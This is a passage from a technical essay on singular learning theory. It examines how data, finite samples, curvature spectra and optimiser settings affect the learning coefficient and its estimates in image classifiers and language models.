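If much of a network's weight space is irrelevant, removing the irrelevant directions should make the network easier to understand. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with a method that describes each layer's activations in new coordinates. It first drops directions in which the activations hardly vary, then those that have almost no effect on the next layer. They compared it with principal component analysis (PCA), which is based only on how much the activations vary.

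The results were best for small fully connected networks that classify CIFAR-10 images. In every layer of all five trained networks, the new coordinates needed fewer connections than PCA to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points. In one network, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough. However, these networks classified fewer than half of the test images correctly.

On five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, the method left about three irrelevant directions in the middle layer across all five models, while PCA left about 14. The method needed fewer connections than PCA in every attention layer, but in only three of the five MLP layers.

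The method gave no substantial improvement on two language models, GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M. In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80% to 95% of the connections with either set of coordinates without raising the loss by more than 0.1 nats, but the remaining connections were too dense to interpret. The researchers conclude that the method in its current form is not applicable to large language models.

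These experiments measured interpretability, not λ. They show that small networks can have activation directions that are irrelevant in practice, but they don't establish that such directions account for the residual of a language model.

One possible difficulty is that a language model uses different weights for different inputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduces a method for finding weight directions that can be removed on some inputs but not on others. Such a direction is degenerate on only part of the data, but it still counts in full towards λ for the whole distribution because removing it raises the loss on the other inputs. A network can therefore use a small part of its weights on each input and still have a high λ overall.

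### Degeneracy that differs between solutions

Murfet is interested in degeneracy that differs between solutions rather than in generic symmetries. In the AXRP interview, he extends his ten-variable example to a loss with several minima. The loss depends on all ten variables near the lowest minimum, on nine near one higher minimum, and on eight near another. These minima have LLCs of 5, 4.5 and 4 respectively, so a Bayesian learner has to trade accuracy against degeneracy.

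Lau and colleagues found differences of this type between training runs of ResNet18, all with the same symmetries. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to lower estimates of the learning coefficient and higher test accuracy, although most of the training losses fell to nearly zero.

Like the comparisons between attention heads, this argument requires only that the estimates be in the right order. An error that adds the same amount to every estimate cancels out, as does the contribution of symmetries when both solutions have the same orbit dimension.

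An error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor also preserves their order, but it changes the predicted amount of data at which a learner switches solutions. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 nats lower than another's and an estimated λ that is higher by 10. We calculate from the free energy formula that a Bayesian learner comes to prefer it after about 9,100 examples. If the estimates are too low by a factor of 100, the true difference in λ is 1,000 and the switch happens after about 1.4 million examples.

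LLC estimates can rank solutions in the wrong order if the error differs between them. For example, a solution with 100 directions of curvature 1 has a true LLC of 50, and one with 1,000 directions of curvature 0.001 has a true LLC of 500, if all other directions are flat. At the sampling and localisation strengths used for the digit classifier, a sampler that has settled would return about 49 for the first and 26 for the second, so the solution with ten times the LLC would appear simpler.

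## Degeneracy from data, finite samples and training noise

Weight symmetries leave the network's output unchanged on every possible input, so the orbit dimension g does not depend on the data. Weight changes that affect the output only on inputs that never occur also leave the loss unchanged, so the learning coefficient λ depends on which inputs occur.

When a network represents the correct answers exactly, λ depends on which inputs can occur, not on how often they occur. Let P and Q be two input distributions where no input is more than C times as likely under P as under Q. For any weights, the excess loss under P is then at most C times the excess loss under Q. Weights with excess loss of at most ε under Q therefore have excess loss of at most Cε under P, so λ cannot be higher under P than under Q. If the same condition holds with P and Q swapped, the two values of λ are equal. For example,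 making one type of input a thousand times rarer leaves λ unchanged, but removing it completely can lower λ.

### Constant pixels and unseen tokens

Much of the border is black in the handwritten digit images, and we take 67 of the 784 pixels to be black in all 60,000 training images. The 1,024 weights leading from each such pixel can take any value without changing the network's output on these images. The 67 pixels therefore free 68,608 weights and lower λ by 34,304. This is 33.5 times the reduction from all the rescaling symmetries, but it only lowers the ceiling on λ from 930,821 to 896,517. One constant pixel more or fewer would change this ceiling by 512.

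Standardising the images so that black becomes a nonzero constant doesn't change the count, because a neuron's bias can then offset any change in the weight from a constant pixel.

The reduction assumes that these pixels are black in every image the data distribution can produce, which we can't establish from 60,000 examples. If one digit in a billion extended into the border, and different border pixels varied in different images, λ would increase again by the full 34,304.

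If a token never occurs in a language model's input, its row of the embedding matrix has no effect on the loss. In Pythia-6.9B, each row has 4,096 weights, so each such token lowers λ by 2,048. A hundred of them would lower it by 204,800, or 0.006% of the quotient count. Even if half of the 50,000 tokens never occurred, the reduction would be only 1.5%.

The embedding matrix is a larger part of the two-layer transformer, so if half of the 5,000 vocabulary entries were missing from the training data, λ would fall by 320,000, about a fifth of the quotient count. But Lau and colleagues trained the model on about five billion tokens, so few entries are likely to be missing.

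The unseen token's row in the unembedding matrix affects the loss, because the token's logit changes the predicted probabilities of all the other tokens. The loss keeps falling as this logit goes to minus infinity.

The text used for sampling affects λ̂ in the same way. If a token is missing from that text, its embedding contributes nothing to λ̂, even if the token was common during training.

### The limit set by the number of examples

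A finite training set leaves many more directions flat. The digit classifier has ten logits, but adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change its prediction, so the prediction for each image depends on nine independent numbers. For all 60,000 images, that makes 540,000 numbers. Since the network has 1,863,690 weights, at least 1,323,690 independent directions in weight space have no first-order effect on the predictions for the training set.

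Near a perfect fit, the curvature of the training loss comes almost entirely from first-order changes in the logits. A quadratic approximation to the loss therefore rises in at most 540,000 independent directions, so its learning coefficient is at most half that, 270,000, or 29% of the quotient count. The flat directions already include those due to constant pixels and rescalings, so we can't subtract them again.

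Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, prove a basic version of this result. A linear model with k parameters and n < k data points has k − n directions that leave every training prediction unchanged. They extend the theorem to generalised linear models, which apply a fixed nonlinearity to a linear model's output. The limit is less strict in a deep network, because directions with no first-order effect on the predictions may still have higher-order effects, which add to λ.

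The limit of 270,000 applies to the training loss, but the definition of λ uses the population loss. A change to the weights that preserves the outputs on 60,000 images will usually alter the output on some other image, which raises the population loss.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) gives an exact example of this difference, using a simplified model that learns a task from examples in its input. The model's Hessian has D² eigenvalues. In the simplest case, the average curvature is the same in every direction, but with only 0.5·D² training samples, half of the eigenvalues are exactly zero. For D = 100 and a quadratic loss, we calculate that λ is 5,000 for the population loss and 2,500 for the training loss.

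When the number of samples equals D², the group of exact zeros disappears, but the density of eigenvalues diverges at zero. Many directions are then nearly flat instead of exactly flat.

The number of examples is not a meaningful limit for language models. A single sequence of 1,024 tokens with a vocabulary of 5,000 provides up to 5.1 million output values, more than the 3.36 million weights of the two-layer transformer. For Pythia-6.9B, fewer than 70 sequences of 2,048 tokens are enough to exceed its number of weights. The limit matters for the digit classifier, but at 270,000 it is still 270 times the classifier's published learning coefficient estimate.

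### Nearly flat directions

As the loss tolerance ε goes to zero, a direction with very small curvature counts in full towards λ, although it may be impossible to detect in practice. Suppose the loss along this direction rises as ½hu² with the distance u from the trained weights, and consider only distances up to R. The loss stays within ε up to a distance of √(2ε/h), so the direction restricts the low-loss region only when ε is below about ½hR².

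For h = 10⁻⁶ and R = 1, that point is at 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats, far below the 0.18 nats by which the sampler raised the digit classifier's loss.

Effective dimensionality, which David MacKay applied to neural networks in 1992, makes the cut-off explicit. If hᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian and z is a positive constant, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}}(z)=\sum_i\frac{h_i}{h_i+z}$$

With z = γ/(nβ), half of N_eff is the resolution formula for λ̂, so the sampler's settings determine the cut-off.

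Maddox and colleagues looked at these directions in a classifier with 2,181 parameters, trained on 1,000 points in the plane. The loss looked constant along the 2,000 directions with the least curvature. The parameter count implies that the classifier has a single output, so the 1,000 points can constrain the parameters to first order in at most 1,000 directions, which leaves at least 1,181 unconstrained. By our calculation, up to 819 of the 2,000 directions could therefore have positive curvature too small to see in the plot.

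They then moved the weights within the 500 flattest directions by half the length of the whole weight vector, and every point kept its label. A move about 100 times smaller in the three steepest directions changed the decision boundary substantially. The flat directions also had little effect on the classifier's predictions away from the training points. So directions that the training set doesn't constrain can have little effect on new data too, though they would still contribute to the exact λ of the population loss.

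Maddox and colleagues found that the effective dimensionality of image classifiers fell with increasing width once the networks could fit the training data almost perfectly. However, they calculated it from only 100 eigenvalues, so it could not exceed 100 at any width. Rescaling the neurons of a ReLU network also changes its effective dimensionality, so they compare only models with the same parameterisation.

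### Measured curvature spectra

Early measurements of the Hessian found a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* that the eigenvalues of well-trained image networks and language models follow a power law. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) had already studied this pattern.

A power-law spectrum has no gap between steep and flat directions, so the result depends on the cut-off. Suppose the k-th largest eigenvalue of the digit classifier is 100·k^(−1.5) and all 1.86 million directions outside the symmetries follow this rule. The true λ would then be 930,821. With the cut-off γ/(nβ) used in the published runs, a settled sampler would return about 370. Lowering the cut-off by a factor of 100 would raise this to about 7,700.

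Recent work has extended these measurements to much larger language models. Their Hessians have billions of eigenvalues, too many to compute individually, so researchers use the Lanczos method, which repeatedly multiplies the Hessian by a vector. After ten steps, it returns ten values, each with an estimate of the share of directions it represents.

In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) used ten steps on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate one of its own models. Nearly all directions fell into one peak near zero. The others made up about 10⁻¹⁰ of the total, or about seven directions by our calculation.

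The peak was at 0.01 in one run and at about 10⁻⁶ in another, and Granziol leaves open whether 10⁻⁶ counts as zero. We doubt that the method can distinguish either value from zero. Rounding errors grow with the largest eigenvalue in magnitude, and this model had some eigenvalues below −80,000. At 32-bit precision, eigenvalues of that size lead to errors of about 0.01.

The large negative eigenvalues also mean that the model was not at a minimum of the loss on this text, so its LLC there is not strictly defined. Whether weights are at a minimum depends on the data. In Pythia-12B, the negative eigenvalues disappeared when Granziol used a larger sample of the model's training data, but large negative ones remained on Wikipedia text.

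In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) again found large negative eigenvalues in a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model. They call this result only indicative because they don't know what data the model was trained on. In Pythia-160M, they found a few isolated large eigenvalues, and using 30 times as much text barely changed the spectrum. This fits our calculation that a small amount of text already provides more constraints than the model has weights.

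Their method compares gradients at two nearby points, and the result depends on the distance between the points. The isolated eigenvalues stood out only for distances between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. The measured spectra are therefore useful for studying the steepest directions, but not for counting how many of the others are exactly flat.

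### Cross-entropy after a perfect fit

Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. Once a classifier labels every training image correctly, multiplying the weights and biases of its last layer by a number above 1 makes it more confident and lowers the loss. As that number grows, the training loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite weights minimise the loss.

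The curvature shrinks along with the loss. With two classes, let m be the margin by which the correct logit exceeds the other. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and for large m both the loss and its second derivative in m are close to e^(−m). At m = 5 each is about 0.0067, and at m = 10 each is about 0.000045. Longer training can therefore make a classifier's loss flatter without changing any of its predicted labels.

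The lower curvature that comes with confident predictions also lowers λ̂. If a direction's curvature is well below the sampler's cut-off, a tenfold drop in that curvature reduces the direction's contribution to λ̂ about tenfold. The effect on the digit classifier is probably smaller, because the sampler raised its loss by 0.18 nats, which moved it to weights where predictions are less confident and the curvature is higher.

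The loss also still has a slope at the trained weights, which can make the estimate λ̂ too low. This effect is small for the classifier. If its training loss is 0.001 nats, the sampler can't lower the loss by more than that, so at a sampling strength of 5,450 the slope can lower λ̂ by at most about 5.

Limiting the size of the weights doesn't solve the problem of definition, because the minimum would then lie on the boundary. Lau and colleagues note that the theory assumes a bounded weight space with an optimum in its interior. At a minimum on the boundary, the loss rises linearly, and each direction in which it does so contributes 1 to λ instead of 1/2.

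The population loss can have a finite minimum even when the training loss does not. Some handwritten digits are ambiguous, and a classifier that is too confident about them has a high average loss on them. Our lower bound of 4,612 for the digit classifier applies at such a minimum.

### Optimiser settings

Training noise influences which weights a network ends up with, so it can affect both the true λ and the curvature. Lau and colleagues varied four training settings for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, one at a time. They trained five networks for each value and kept the sampler's settings fixed within each comparison.

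| Setting | Values | Training steps | Sampler steps | λ̂ as the setting increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | 30,000 | 3,000 | falls |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | 100,000 | 2,500 | rises |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | 20,000 | 3,000 | falls |
| L2 penalty | 0 to 0.1 | 15,000 or 50,000 | 2,000 | falls |

The L2 penalty, often called weight decay, adds a multiple of the squared length of the weight vector to the training loss. Lau and colleagues repeated the learning rate and batch size runs with momentum and found similar results. They plot the effect sizes with 95% confidence intervals but do not tabulate them.

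The design can't distinguish a change in the true λ from a change in curvature. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the standard nβ is about 4,620. We calculate that, with a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3,000 steps, a direction with a curvature of about 0.25 contributes half its true share of λ to the estimate, and a flatter direction contributes less. If two networks each had 10,000 curved directions, with a curvature of 0.1 in the first network and 0.05 in the second, and all other directions were flat, the true λ would be 5,000 for both, but the estimates would be about 1,210 and 650.

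Higher learning rates are likely to reduce curvature directly. Ordinary gradient descent can't settle where the largest curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. This limit is 400 for a learning rate of 0.005 and 10 for 0.2. The fall in λ̂ could therefore come from smaller curvature, even if the number of curved directions stays the same.

Momentum, by contrast, raises this limit. With a learning rate of 0.05, a momentum of 0.9 raises it from 40 to 76, so the limit can't explain why λ̂ falls. But this much momentum makes the effective step size about ten times as large, so these networks may get further beyond a perfect fit in the same number of steps, which would also reduce their curvature.

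That explanation doesn't work as well for batch size. Networks trained with batches of 1,024 process 64 times as many images as those trained with batches of 16, and their gradients are less noisy. If this gives them a lower training loss, the flattening after a perfect fit should lower their estimates, but their estimates are higher. The batch-size results are therefore better evidence that training noise leads to a different kind of solution, although the difference could still be in curvature.

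In the L2 comparison, Lau and colleagues left the penalty out of the loss they used for sampling, so the sampled loss still has a slope at a minimum of the penalised loss. With a penalty of 0.01 and a weight vector of length 10, the slope is 0.2. We calculate that in flat directions this slope would lower the estimate λ̂ by about 43 over a chain of 2,000 steps. Since the bias grows with the square of the slope, a stronger penalty can lower λ̂ without any change in the true λ.

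On the handwritten digits, entropy-SGD gave lower estimates than ordinary SGD, but the difference is small compared with their distance from the quotient count. The lower estimates are unsurprising, since entropy-SGD minimises the same local free energy that the estimator is derived from. An optimiser designed to find wide low-loss regions could do so by finding flatter directions, more free directions or both.

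*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect training noise to favour a lower true λ. It models the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material whose fractal dimension is the LLC. Under its assumptions, which include large batches, the weights end up distributed like a modified Bayesian posterior that also depends on which regions SGD can reach.

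In this model, the distance the weights travel grows with time t as t^(d_s/(2λ)), where the constant d_s describes how much of the region SGD can visit. The prediction depends only on the ratio of d_s to λ. If the estimates λ̂ are all too low by the same factor, the d_s fitted from them will be too low by that factor as well, and the prediction won't change. Agreement with this formula therefore can't confirm the absolute size of λ̂.

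Weight symmetries can also affect training in ways that g/2 does not measure. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) studies the rotations of GPT-2's attention heads, which span 580,608 dimensions, or about 0.5% of its parameters. The loss has no gradient along these directions, but under some optimisers the symmetry produces conserved quantities similar to angular momentum, which can slow training. Several simple optimisers performed better when random, untrained query and value biases were added to break the symmetry. Symmetries might therefore influence which solution a network reaches, and so its residual degeneracy, but these experiments compared loss and reasoning performance rather than λ.
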